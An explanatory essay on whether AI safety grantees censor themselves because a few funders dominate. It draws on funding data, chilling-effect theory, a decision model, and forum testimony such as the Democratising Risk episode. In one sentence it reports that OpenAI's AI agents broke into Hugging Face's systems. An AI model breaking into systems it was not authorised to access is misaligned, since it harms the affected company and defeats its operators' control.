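# Do funders discourage dissent in AI safety? Grantee dependence, self-censorship and how to test for it

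## Who pays for AI safety work and who decides

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes technical research on how such systems behave and policy work on what companies and governments should do about them. Some of the people who do this work are at AI companies, universities or government institutes. Much of the rest of the work happens at nonprofits that depend on grants, and a few donors supply most of the grant money. The largest source by far is a married couple, Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

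A nonprofit in that position may find it hard to criticize its funder's conduct, the strategy its funder backs, or an AI company in which its funder has an interest. People in the field disagree about how much the concentration of money affects candor, and many of those who argue about it have received grants, awarded them or applied without success. Part of the disagreement is about who can reject a grant, at what stage, and how soon the grantee has to apply again.

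### The largest funder

Tuna and Moskovitz give through Good Ventures, a foundation they started in 2011. They rely on a separate organization, Coefficient Giving, to research and recommend most of their grants. It grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, so older documents use that name. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes it works on, along with others such as malaria and farm animal welfare.

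In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, Alexander Berger (2025), attributed the separation from Good Ventures largely to a long-held ambition to work for many donors. The organization began to support other donors in earnest only in 2024, and Berger was surprised by how well it went at first. Donors other than Good Ventures accounted for about 15% of the money that Open Philanthropy raised or directed that year across all causes. Berger noted that each partner brings its own "preferences and limitations", so the spread of grants across causes reflects the leadership's judgment less than it once did. The public grants database generally leaves out these other donors, so an outsider who counts grants there is mostly counting those funded by Good Ventures.

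### From application to payment

*What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (Julian Hazell, 2026) describes how grant proposals are assessed, based on the author's two and a half years on the organization's AI governance and policy team. A program officer, the staff member who handles grants in the applicant's area, reads the proposal, investigates, and writes a recommendation for senior colleagues if it looks worth funding. These colleagues may know much less about the area, so the officer has to argue the case to them. If they agree, the recommendation goes to the donor, who can still refuse.

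Officers learn roughly which grants the donor will refuse. Hazell writes that funders sometimes have "firm preferences" against work an officer would otherwise support. He didn't find this a great problem, though he knows others who had much bigger issues with it. In June 2024 Good Ventures set such limits publicly when it announced that it would stop funding certain sub-areas.

Officers can also do more than accept or reject a proposal. According to Hazell, they can ask for a budget that grows one line of work and shrinks another, lengthen or shorten the grant, suggest a hire, or make the second half of the money conditional on milestones. All of this can happen before applicants have received anything, when they have strong reason to agree. Hazell adds that officers have to choose their words carefully, because a clumsy email from someone who controls money carries more weight than its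 author intended.

Sometimes a grant officer decides what the field lacks, sketches an organization to supply it and then looks for a founder, a practice grantmakers call active grantmaking. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum under the name lukeprog (2026), Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient reports that his team has shifted toward this approach and closed an open call for proposals to make room for it. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to steer money and careers to where they do the most good. Many AI safety funders and grantees come out of it, and much of the argument about funding happens on its forum.) A group that begins this way is likely to agree with its funder's strategy from the start, because the strategy existed before the group did.

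Applicants see little of how funders make decisions. Hazell regularly saw plausible proposals fail, or sit in the queue too long, because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. He roughly estimates that the equivalent of only 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate AI safety grants. Unless the grant officer explains a refusal, the applicant has to guess whether it reflects a lack of staff time, the proposal's merits, the donor's tastes or punishment for criticism.

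### Renewals and runway

A grant covers a fixed period, after which the organization needs a further grant, called a renewal, to continue. If the organization has one main funder, its staff's jobs depend on the renewal. An organization's runway is how long it could keep paying its staff from the money it already has.

A group on a short grant is never far from its next funding decision. Suppose a group has a twelve-month grant and its funder takes four months to decide on the next one. To avoid a gap, the group must apply by month eight, so it spends a third of every year with a request pending, and a careful director will want to be on good terms with the funder well before applying. With a three-year grant, a request is pending for only four months in thirty-six. If the group makes an awkward public criticism early in the first year, the funder has about two years to forget it before the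 group applies again.

In the comments under Muehlhauser's post, a Coefficient grantmaker who goes by cb wrote that some renewals go through very quickly, while for others officers spend longer with the grantee on plans, key hires and strategy. Muehlhauser gave several reasons why a group that Coefficient thinks well of might still be short of money. It may want a wider mix of funders, and money from elsewhere is scarcer than Coefficient's. It may have had a grant recently, and the staff can't re-examine every grantee's needs every few months. Or it may be waiting for a renewal or expansion that nobody has time to investigate soon. These innocent explanations are probably the common ones, but they do little to reassure a director who has just published something critical and then hears nothing for four months.

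How exposed that director is depends on who else would pay. Dependence here means the share of an organization's budget that one funder supplies and no other funder would replace. A group that gets 80% of its budget from Coefficient, but has two other donors eager to replace that money, is less dependent on Coefficient than a group that gets 40% and has no other donor to turn to.

### The other funders

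The *ai safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum from mid-2026, lists eleven funders with estimates of what each gives to AI safety. Coefficient's $400 million is about 72% of the $554 million listed for 2025.

| Funder | 2025, $ million | Expected in 2026, $ million |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 |
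| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | no estimate |
| Five others | 26 | 50 |
| Total | 554 | 1,780 |

These are best guesses from public information, and some of the money is counted twice, once when a large funder gives it to a smaller one and again when the smaller one passes it on. The Coefficient figure for 2025 covers only published grants, so the true total may be higher. The list leaves out government programs and the companies' own safety teams. The largest figure for 2026 can be checked against a first-hand estimate from Muehlhauser, who expected Coefficient to direct around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone.

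Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which started in 2019 and uses people from the field as temporary grantmakers. Scott Alexander, a writer who has sometimes been one of them, explained in the same comment thread that they look into applicants for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists among Tallinn's priorities efforts to restrict AI, including speed limits, liability laws and off-switches. Groups that want development slowed therefore have a second possible funder, though a much smaller one.

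The Long-Term Future Fund began in 2017 as a project of the Centre for Effective Altruism. It makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. In mid-2026 it was in a transition that could delay payments. Longview Philanthropy mostly advises wealthy donors, so most of the money in its row belongs to them.

Funders with different names sometimes share the same source of money. The research nonprofit FAR.AI runs a grant program for academics and independent researchers that, according to its *Grantmaking* page, is funded entirely by $12 million from Open Philanthropy. Lightcone Commons, a fund that opened in 2026, counts Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund among its first funders. A grantee that lists three funders on its website may ultimately get most of its money from one couple.

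### Companies as employers and donors

AI companies pay for safety work most directly by hiring the people who do it. Those employees don't need grants, but the companies also matter to researchers who do. MATS, a research training program, began with a $250,000 grant from Open Philanthropy in 2019. According to a passage by Berger that Hazell quotes, its alumni now make up a meaningful portion of the safety staff at some of the biggest companies and government institutes. A young researcher at a nonprofit may therefore be thinking about both the funder who renews the grant and the company that might offer the next job.

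The companies and their owners also give money away, and in 2026 the sums became very large. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The *ai safety funder bulletin* lists it as giving nothing to AI safety in 2025 and guesses that it will give $250 million in 2026, based on a plan to give away $1 billion across all causes. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, runs the team responsible. In the table, Coefficient's share falls from 72% to an expected 56%, but nearly a third of the 2026 money from other funders would come from the OpenAI Foundation. This money would do little for a group that wants to rely less on one dominant funder so that it can speak freely about OpenAI.

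Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at $83 a share. Trading began on November 19, and the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. The listing matters to nonprofits because it puts a market price on stock that shareholders have promised to charity and eventually lets them sell it.

The largest pledge comes from Anthropic's seven co-founders, who have each promised 80% of their equity. Tatiana Sataua (2026), in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*, counts about 1.69 billion shares among them. At $83 a share, the pledge is worth about $112 billion. The pledges are not binding, however. Nicole Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, quotes the company's filing, which describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, and the founders have yet to settle the timing, the amounts or the recipients.

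Employees have a firmer arrangement, in which the company matches the shares they pledge, three for one for longer-serving employees and one for one for newer ones. About half of the staff take part. Canelakes cites an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that employees have pledged about $23 billion in stock.

Anthropic has put 5% of its shares (846.8 million, worth about $70 billion at the offering price) into a company-owned Public Benefit Fund. Little in the announcement suggests that safety nonprofits will receive much of this money. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives AI's effect on workers as its example of what the fund might address, and says that research relevant to AI safety stays inside the company. It also rules out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. The company funds advocacy separately, and in 2026 it gave $40 million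 to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

### Whether new donors mean more independence

There is a good case that having more donors would make grantees freer to dissent. If half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees give, there will be about 2,600 donors with their own opinions, and a grantee is less likely to offend all of them at once than to offend one couple. James Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, quotes Berger as saying that Coefficient might grow a lot but that he does not expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs a nonprofit for wild animal welfare, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder, and he sees an outsize role for midsize donors.

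But an extra donor helps a critic only if that donor decides separately, and there are reasons to doubt that many will. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) notes that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to effective altruism, the same circle as the existing funders and many grantees. New donors may also get their advice from the same people. Muehlhauser mentions dozens of other AI safety funders whom Coefficient already advises, some with billions to give, and Hazell describes grantmakers at different funders comparing notes on their decisions. The few dozen people who direct current funding could therefore end up directing much of the new money.

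The other difficulty is the source of the donors' wealth. Alina Maria Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that outside scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million grant from Coefficient. OpenAI brought in Redwood after its own AI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The example doesn't fit her argument well, because Coefficient's main donor made his fortune at Facebook, although he was also an early investor in Anthropic and has since moved that stake into a nonprofit. The argument applies better to the coming donors, who will hold stock in the companies that safety groups are supposed to watch. Some will still run those companies. Under the structure set out in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company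 jointly owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, although a separate trust can elect most of the board. Sataua reports that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say in how that block votes.

A group with Anthropic money would sometimes be criticizing its donors' employer or the source of the donation itself, while a group with Good Ventures money mostly risks annoying a donor less directly connected to the target of its criticism. None of this shows that donors with Anthropic money would punish a critic.

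Little of the Anthropic money is available yet. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to hold part of theirs until November 2027. A safety group that falls out with Coefficient before then will have to seek replacement funding mainly from the funders in the table.

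## What counts as a chilling effect

A director who depends on one funder has a reason not to criticize it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether she keeps quiet for that reason, because silence looks the same whatever causes it. Calling her silence part of a chilling effect means claiming that she has a criticism of the funder, its strategy or a company in which it has an interest, that she would voice it if doing so wouldn't harm her, and that she stays silent because she expects the funder's reaction to harm her. One such decision is self-censorship, and many such decisions with a common cause make up a chilling effect.

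The idea of a chilling effect comes from American free-speech law. Penney (2022), in *Understanding Chilling Effects*, traces the term to a 1951 law review article and its prominence to Supreme Court cases over the following years. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the Court concluded that if critics of officials had to guarantee the truth of every factual claim or face almost unlimited libel damages, they would hold back even true criticism, for fear that they could not prove it in court or afford to try. In the standard account, which the legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave in 1978, people refrain from lawful speech because they fear punishment and cannot be sure how the legal process will treat them. Schauer counted the loss of a government benefit as a punishment, alongside fines, prison and civil liability. A grantee is in a similar position to someone who might lose such a benefit,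 because she may lose funding she needs.

Penney thinks this account is too narrow. He argues that people who are unsure what they can safely say mostly follow the norms around them, so a chilling effect produces agreeable speech as well as silence. If that is the main mechanism among grantees, finding more funders would help less than one might hope, because grantees would still be surrounded by the same colleagues and their norms.

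Penney also cites an older and more demanding idea of liberty, which the historian Quentin Skinner found in seventeenth-century English writers. They held that merely knowing one lives under a power that could interfere at will limits one's liberty. By that standard, a dependent grantee is unfree even if her funder is benevolent. A chilling effect also requires that she have something to say and hold it back.

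The definition covers silence whether or not it does any harm. For example, a grantee who drops a baseless accusation because she fears losing her grant has censored herself, even though her silence does not harm the field.

### Other reasons for silence

A funder retaliates when it refuses or cuts funding because of criticism. Retaliation can happen without a chilling effect if nobody else learns why the critic lost the grant. A chilling effect without retaliation is harder to recognize. Suppose the director of a research group publishes a harsh critique of her funder, and six months later the funder declines to renew her grant because the group's research has been weak for two years. Other grantees see a critique followed by a refusal, and several shelve their own critical posts. The funder has caused a chilling effect without retaliating, perhaps only by failing to explain its decision.

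Selection means funding or hiring people who already agree. It can fill a field with supporters of one strategy without silencing anyone, since the people who disagree are working elsewhere. Selection is hard to distinguish from self-censorship when applicants adapt to the funder. A researcher who doubts the funder's strategy might endorse it in her proposal, win the grant and keep her doubts to herself from then on, while the funder believes it has selected a supporter.

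Tailoring a proposal does not by itself count as self-censorship. Kempner (2008) studied health researchers whose grants politicians had attacked. In *The Chilling Effect*, she points out that all researchers edit their plans to fit funders' priorities, and she reserves "self-censorship" for silences that the political controversy produced. For AI safety grants, a reasonable line separates offering work the funder wants to pay for from hiding an opinion it would not want to hear.

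Some grantees simply agree with their funder. The harder cases are those where the job may have helped produce the agreement. Someone might join a safety group with strong doubts about cooperating with AI companies, spend four years among colleagues who favor cooperation, on a salary that depends on it, and end up sincerely in favor. This is not a chilling effect, because she isn't withholding her opinion. The money may still have changed that opinion, but an anonymous survey would not detect the change, because she would give the same answer with or without her name attached.

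Deference is different again, because the person still has doubts. Suppose a director thinks her funder overrates a company's commitment to safety. She knows that the program officer talks to the company's staff and hears things he can't repeat, so she assumes he knows better and says nothing. One way to classify her silence is to ask whether she would speak up if her grant were safe for ten years. If she wouldn't, she is deferring. She may not know the answer herself, and it is more comfortable to think the program officer knows something she doesn't than to admit she is afraid for her job.

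People also stay quiet in public out of ordinary discretion. They keep confidences, raise complaints in private first, or withhold something because they think publishing it would do damage. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists*, a research review, reports that concern about harm is a common motive for censorship in science. In AI safety, a policy researcher might find a flaw in a bill that his funder supports and wait until after the vote to publish it, because the bill's opponents would use it. He may sincerely want to protect the bill, but it would be revealing to know whether he would have waited as long with a flaw in a bill that the funder opposed.

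### The decision to speak

Schauer regarded the theory of chilling effects as a branch of decision theory, and a simple model of the grantee's choice fits on one line. She speaks if

b > p × L + s

The private benefit of speaking is b, which includes the relief of having been honest. The speaker's estimate of the chance that the group will lose funding as a result is p, and L is the size of that loss. The social penalty, such as less friendly colleagues and fewer invitations, is s. All but p are measured in dollars. People don't really put a dollar value on honesty, so the model is better for comparing situations than for predicting what a particular person will do.

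The probability p is only the risk that the criticism adds. If a director thinks she has a 20% chance of losing the grant if she stays silent and a 25% chance if she speaks, p is 5%.

If one funder supplies 70% of a group's $2 million annual budget and no other funder would replace that money, L is $1.4 million. If the director believes that p is 5%, the expected loss is $70,000. If the funder supplied 20% of the budget instead, L would be $400,000 and the expected loss, at the same p, would be $20,000.

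| Believed risk from speaking | Expected loss at 70% dependence | Expected loss at 20% dependence |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $14,000 | $4,000 |
| 5% | $70,000 | $20,000 |
| 20% | $280,000 | $80,000 |

A chilling effect depends on grantees' beliefs as much as on their budgets. The heavily dependent director who puts the risk at 1% has a smaller expected loss ($14,000) than the lightly dependent one who puts it at 5% ($20,000). A funder could therefore reduce a chilling effect by persuading grantees that the risk is low, without giving up any of its share of the field.

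These figures are probably too small for heavily dependent groups. They cover only one year's money, and if the renewal at stake would have lasted three years, the expected loss rises from $70,000 to $210,000. An expected loss also averages two very different outcomes, since the group either keeps its grant or loses 70% of its income. A group that loses 20% can cut a few posts and carry on, but one that loses 70% will probably close, and most directors would pay a good deal to avoid a 5% chance of that.

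The funding belongs to the group, and the person deciding whether to dissent may have less at stake than the group does. A junior researcher with another job offer loses little if the group closes, though colleagues without another offer may press him to keep quiet.

The social penalty for speaking matters because a chilling effect, as defined here, requires a penalty from the funder. Suppose speaking is worth $50,000 to a director. If she expects to lose $70,000 in funding and faces a social penalty equivalent to $10,000, a guaranteed grant would free her to speak. If the figures are $20,000 and $60,000, she would stay silent even with a guaranteed grant, because of her peers. The penalties peers support can be severe. In the surveys that *Prosocial motives* cites, between 9% and 25% of academics, and 43% of PhD students, supported campaigns to dismiss scholars who report controversial findings.

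If the funding loss is $30,000 and the social penalty is equivalent to another $30,000, the two together silence her, but she would speak if either were removed. In a case like that, it is correct to blame either the money or the culture for her silence.

Critics tend to gain little from their criticism because most of the value goes to other people. Suppose a public critique would stop the field from wasting $1 million on a bad project, and the critic's own group would receive 1% of the saving. The group would gain $10,000 but face an expected loss of $70,000, so its director keeps quiet, although the field would gain about fourteen times what she risks. Even at 20% dependence, the expected loss would be $20,000, and she would need some other motive to speak.

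### How silence can outlast the danger

The p in the model is a belief, and it can be wrong. Suppose that a funder would never punish a critic, but every grantee thinks the risk is 5% and nobody values speaking at more than $70,000. Nobody speaks, so nobody finds out that the funder wouldn't punish them. The funder may be misled too, because it hears no complaints and could reasonably conclude that its grantees have none.

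A funder's promise not to retaliate helps only a little, because a vindictive funder could make the same promise. Seeing a few critics keep their grants is also weak evidence. If criticism carried a 5% risk of losing a grant, and renewal were otherwise certain, there would still be an 86% chance that three critics would all be renewed. With 59 critics, the chance that all would be renewed would fall below 5%. Few funders have that many public critics among their grantees, and a single unexplained refusal would revive the fear of retaliation.

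Kempner's study shows how much researchers will censor themselves even when none of them loses a grant. In July 2003 Patrick Toomey, a Republican congressman, proposed canceling five grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Four of the grants were for research on sexual behavior. The House rejected the proposal by two votes. That October a congressional staffer mistakenly sent the NIH a list of more than 250 grants held by 157 researchers. Most of the grants were for research on sexual behavior, drug use and other topics related to HIV. The NIH reviewed and defended the grants, and all of them kept their funding.

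In 2006 Kempner surveyed the researchers named in the affair, and 82 of them (51%) replied. Half said they now removed "red flag" words from the titles and abstracts of their NIH applications. One replaced "sex workers" with "women at risk". Another 17% had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them, and 7% had reframed studies to make them less sensitive. Some said NIH project officers had advised them to change their wording.

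Most of the researchers (71%) agreed that the controversy had created a chilling effect, but only 34% thought it had made them less likely to get NIH money. Kempner attributes this difference to their belief that their caution was protecting them. That belief makes a mistaken fear even harder to correct, because a researcher who censors herself and then wins a grant can credit the self-censorship.

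The researchers in the study had some reason to be afraid, since Toomey's proposal nearly passed. The threat also came from legislators rather than from the agency that paid the researchers. The answers are self-reported, and the people most upset by the affair may have been the most likely to reply. But the researchers changed what they wrote and studied even though every grant had survived, so grantees may not feel free to speak even when their funder has never withdrawn a grant.

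### Preference falsification and thresholds

A grantee who says nothing about a strategy she doubts is censoring herself. Some people go further and state views they don't hold because of social or material pressure, for example by telling a conference that they support a strategy they doubt. The economist Timur Kuran calls this preference falsification.

Kuran (1989) uses the idea in *Sparks and prairie fires* to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone. In September 1977 a CIA study described Iran as an island of stability, and sixteen months later the Shah had fled. Kuran argues that this came as a surprise because many Iranians had hidden their opposition from the government, foreign observers and each other.

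In his model, each person chooses which side to support in public based on reputation and integrity. Reputation matters because each side rewards its supporters, and a bigger side can offer bigger rewards. Integrity matters because people suffer when they say what they don't believe, and suffer more the further it is from their real opinion. The model leaves out how much each person cares which side wins, because one person's voice hardly affects the outcome. That assumption fits a country better than it fits AI safety, where a few dozen people direct most of the grants and one good argument might change a decision. But even a critic who succeeds receives only a small part of the benefit.

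As more people join the opposition, joining becomes more attractive, and each person has a point at which she would switch. The same can happen among grantees, because a funder can drop one critic more easily than ten, and a critic with company faces less social disapproval. Suppose that speaking first costs $70,000, and that the cost falls by $10,000 for each person who has already spoken. A director who values speaking at $55,000 will wait until two others have spoken.

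A person's threshold, in the sociologist Mark Granovetter's term, is the number of others who must speak out before that person will. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes a crowd of 100 people on the edge of a riot, but the same arithmetic applies to ten grantees who privately share a criticism. If their thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9, the grantee with threshold 0 speaks first, which is enough for the grantee with threshold 1, and so on until all ten have spoken. If the threshold of 1 is raised to 2 and the others stay the same, only the first grantee speaks, because everyone else is waiting for at least two voices.

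All ten people hold the same criticism in both cases, and the only difference is one person's willingness to speak. Yet an outsider would see a revolt in one case and a lone malcontent among nine satisfied colleagues in the other. This is why Granovetter warns against inferring what individuals think from what a group does.

Small differences within a group may matter less in practice than they do in Granovetter's model. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in individual behavior makes the outcome less sensitive to them. In the stalled example, if any of the nine silent directors happens to speak, two people have now spoken and the rest follow. A silence that lasts for years therefore suggests more than a single gap between thresholds: either most people's thresholds are high, or few of them have much to say.

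Silence can also persist when many people disagree. In one of Kuran's examples, a fifth of the population wholeheartedly prefers the opposition, yet nobody supports it in public because each person expects that nobody else will, and their silence confirms the expectation. Someone could in principle poll people about their private views, but Kuran doubts that an ordinary member of society would, since polling takes time and money and would mostly benefit others. A funder or a research group has more reason to try, and some survey techniques can hide who gave which answer.

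His theory needs care when applied to grantees, because the people in his model must publicly support one side or the other, while a grantee can usually say nothing. Any chilling effect in AI safety therefore probably consists much more of missing criticism than of false praise. The theory can also explain too much, because anyone who already suspects hidden dissent can treat silence as a sign of it, even though contented people are silent too.

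Later testimony can also be unreliable. Kuran writes that after a revolution, people exaggerate how early they lost faith in the old order because having opposed it early now benefits them. If a funder falls out of favor, some of its former grantees may likewise remember more private doubt than they had.

### From dependence to silence

The argument that dependence chills criticism can be set out as five premises, each of which needs its own evidence.

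1. Some grantees depend heavily on one funder. Budgets show how much the funder supplies, and other funders would have to say whether they would replace it.
2. Some of these grantees hold criticisms that they would voice if it cost them nothing. A gap between what people say under their names and what they say anonymously would support this. So would criticism from people who have left the field, especially if they wrote it down before they left.
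3. They believe that speaking would put their funding at risk. Grantees can report this themselves, preferably as a number. A general statement of fear does not distinguish a believed risk of 1% from one of 20%, and in the example above that is the difference between $14,000 and $280,000.
4. For some of them, the expected loss of funding is what prevents them from speaking. The best evidence would follow the same people as their dependence changes, for instance when a second funder appears. Comparing dependent groups with independent ones is easier but less reliable, because a funder that selects people who agree with it will have quiet grantees anyway.
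5. Nobody else makes the same criticism equally well. If academics, journalists or groups with other funders publish it, the grantees are still censoring themselves, but the field loses little. To check this, one would compare what grantees say in private with what other people have already published.

If all five hold, dependence on a funder is depriving the field of criticism it would otherwise hear. This can happen even if the funder has never punished anyone, but the remedy depends on whether it has. Grantees who overestimate the risk of punishment need better evidence of how the funder treats its critics, while those who estimate it correctly need the funder to change its behavior or need another source of money.

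## What people say about holding back criticism

Criticism that people keep to themselves can't be observed directly, so the evidence on self-censorship starts with what people say about their own silence and other people's. Most of this testimony appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum between late 2021 and 2023, and much of it is anonymous. The fullest account comes from two researchers who used their names and published their criticism anyway.

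### The *Democratising Risk* episode

In late 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp published a paper on the study of existential risks, which are disasters that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Cremer was at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They argued that the field relied too heavily on a "techno-utopian approach", which combines the hope that technology will transform human beings, the moral view that the best future is the one with the most well-being, and longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future is a priority. They wanted a wider range of people to decide which risks are worth taking.

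Cremer and Kemp (2021) described the review of their paper *Democratising Risk* in a forum post of the same name. They went through 28 versions and consulted more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half for their expected skepticism. Many reviewers disagreed courteously and improved the paper. Others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent its publication, which Cremer and Kemp attributed largely to fear of offending key funders. These scholars told them in private that criticizing central figures in effective altruism might make it impossible to get money from sources such as Open Philanthropy. Cremer and Kemp said they did not know whether the fear was warranted. They also wrote that they had already lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in the arguments over the paper.

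Cremer and Kemp experienced the pressure themselves and wrote about it at the time. But the scholars were asking someone else to keep quiet, which isn't self-censorship, and their request failed. The private thanks Cremer and Kemp received are better evidence of self-censorship. Some people wrote that they had independently reached the same conclusions but did not want their names connected with those conclusions. Cremer and Kemp don't say how many of these people feared for their funding and how many for their friendships.

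Several funders replied under the post. Will MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, said he was sorry and offered to fund in-depth criticism of the movement's ideas. One grantmaker promised that the paper would not count as a "black mark" against the authors or their institutions in his decisions. Another commenter wrote that whoever had warned the authors "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". Such promises are easy to make, but these were made in public, so a later refusal would be embarrassing.

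One person who recommends grants said that criticism of orthodoxy would count strongly in an applicant's favor if it was well argued. Other commenters disagreed about whether anyone could apply that condition fairly. A user called Rubi thought the paper was poorly argued and blamed the hostility mainly on that. Rubi held that funders are right to stop paying people who consistently make bad arguments, but did not think this paper came close to justifying it. Another user, Guy, replied that it is hard to separate judging an argument's quality from disagreeing with its conclusion. If Guy is right, a promise to reward good criticism offers critics only limited reassurance, because the people they criticize may decide whether it is good.

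A commenter who had spent three years at the Centre for Effective Altruism and was about to join Open Philanthropy checked the grant records and concluded that the scholars' fear of losing funding was unwarranted. The Future of Humanity Institute had dozens of researchers and a steady flow of Open Philanthropy grants, and he found it inconceivable that one paper would end that funding. Kemp's institute did not appear in the grants database, so it had no grants to lose.

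Cremer largely agreed with him. She had asked the scholars for evidence and found their arguments unconvincing, and her own experience of Open Philanthropy's staff suggested the opposite. She was worried because some of the scholars had influence over junior researchers' grants and jobs, and had acted on their belief whether or not it was true. A funder's promises do little about that, because a junior researcher whose supervisor is afraid of the funder still has to deal with the supervisor, and the funder may never hear about it.

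The scholars' own account is missing because the authors withheld the scholars' names to protect their privacy. One reviewer, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, did comment under the post, but only because another commenter had hinted that he might be Rubi. He denied it, asked the moderators to check, and said that he was on leave, had not read the final paper and would not join the discussion. According to the authors, he had called the paper polemical several times and had advised them to concentrate on one section and to compare the techno-utopian approach with its alternatives. Nothing in the exchange links him to the warnings about funding.

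Cremer also posted answers to questions from reviewers of early drafts, who had asked whether the authors hated longtermism and whether they were being unfair to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Some reviewers found the language too harsh, and others wanted it harsher. So some of the resistance was to the paper's content. A senior scholar who thinks a paper is unfair may also find it easier to say that the funders won't like it than to say that he doesn't. The authors' account can't rule this out, although more than one scholar seems to have given funding as the reason.

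Emile Torres, a hostile critic of longtermism, later said they had co-written an earlier version of the paper, and some forum users wondered whether that explained its reception. Cremer replied that the people who had urged her not to publish didn't know Torres had been involved, and that what they read was by then a completely different paper. She and Kemp had parted from Torres because they wanted a different tone and content, because Torres had already published much of the early draft separately, and partly because they expected readers to dismiss the arguments if Torres's name was on them. The last reason is a clear example of a social penalty affecting what critics publish without a funder being involved.

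Nobody in the exchange pointed to a grant that either institute lost over the paper, which was the feared outcome. Cremer wrote in her reply about Torres that effective altruists had so far been kind to her since publication.

### People describing their own experience

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was a major donor to effective altruism, collapsed in November 2022. A former funder commented on the forum afterwards that, in their experience, a grantee that depends too much on one funder has an incentive to cater to that funder and keep quiet about possible criticisms. The commenter had found the lack of honest feedback frustrating and hard to fix. Even an anonymous survey did not help much, because a grantee with a specific complaint usually can't describe it without revealing which grant it concerns and therefore who is speaking.

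The same commenter thought Open Philanthropy was more open to criticism than almost any other philanthropy, but suspected that people still held back. The commenter's example was its $70 million award to the Gates Foundation, which had a $55 billion endowment. The commenter had not seen anyone ask why such a rich foundation needed the money, and had seen only another funder, who did not depend on Open Philanthropy, criticize the wider program. This is consistent with dependence silencing people, but it is only one case. The commenter also allowed that the award might have had a good explanation, in which case many people may have had no objection.

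Another forum user said they used to think that people who feared losing jobs or grants for criticizing the movement were suffering from social anxiety. The user later felt ashamed of that view, after an explicitly longtermist organization rejected their application straight away because they weren't convinced of longtermism. The user had already published their doubts in an essay that the movement's own introductory handbook included as its critical piece on the subject.

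In this case the user did suffer the kind of loss people fear, though it was a job rather than a grant. The organization was courteous and open about its reason, and the user did not resent it. This is selection rather than retaliation, since an organization with a mission may reasonably want staff who believe in it. But the distinction offers little comfort to somebody deciding whether to publish similar doubts, because they could still lose a job over them.

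Some critics report being treated much better. One blogger whose blog is devoted to criticizing effective altruism wrote that he is regularly invited to speak at the movement's events, and that its members respond more openly than those of many other intellectual communities he belongs to. But he added that he had been frightened at times and had to watch how he spoke to be heard.

### Anonymous and secondhand reports

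In January 2023, about ten people anonymously published a critique of effective altruism more than 20,000 words long. Most worked on existential risk, and most either had insecure jobs that depended on grants or were living on savings while they applied for funding. They said they were anonymous because open criticism would endanger their careers, access to the movement's spaces and chances of ever getting funded again. Their account is first-hand evidence of what they feared.

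It is much weaker as evidence of how funders behave. The authors distinguished shallow critiques, such as technical adjustments written in the movement's own language, from deep ones that question its fundamental ideas or its powerful figures. They believed that a deep critique would drastically reduce one's chances of a grant. They inferred this from who got funded, how alike the grantmakers seemed, the close social ties between donors and leading scholars, and stories of people whose superiors had discouraged them from criticizing prominent figures. They accepted that the funders who promised to tolerate criticism were sincere, but didn't think it was safe to rely on the promise.

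Their most troubling example was an entry in a contest for criticism of effective altruism, held before FTX collapsed. The entry warned about the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Bankman-Fried. Its author used a pseudonym for fear of harm to their career, and the entry won no prize. A related comment gave reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried himself. It received heavy downvotes, and its author eventually deleted it. The entry's warning reached the public, but it might have carried more weight under a real name. Disapproval from other forum users seems to have led to the comment's deletion, since no funder was involved in the voting as far as anyone knows.

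One former researcher at an effective altruist organization was not persuaded. The anonymous authors told him they had few examples because a chilling effect keeps criticism from appearing. There would also be few examples if there were no chilling effect, so this can't settle the argument. The authors could have anonymously described criticisms they had dropped, with dates and reasons, but they offered Cremer and Kemp's paper and their own critique instead. He replied that it is somewhat self-fulfilling to publish under a pseudonym and then cite the pseudonym as proof that critics need one. He had seen no evidence that Cremer and Kemp got the reception they described. He also named critics who had done well, including a teenager who had attacked the movement's views on economic growth and been richly rewarded.

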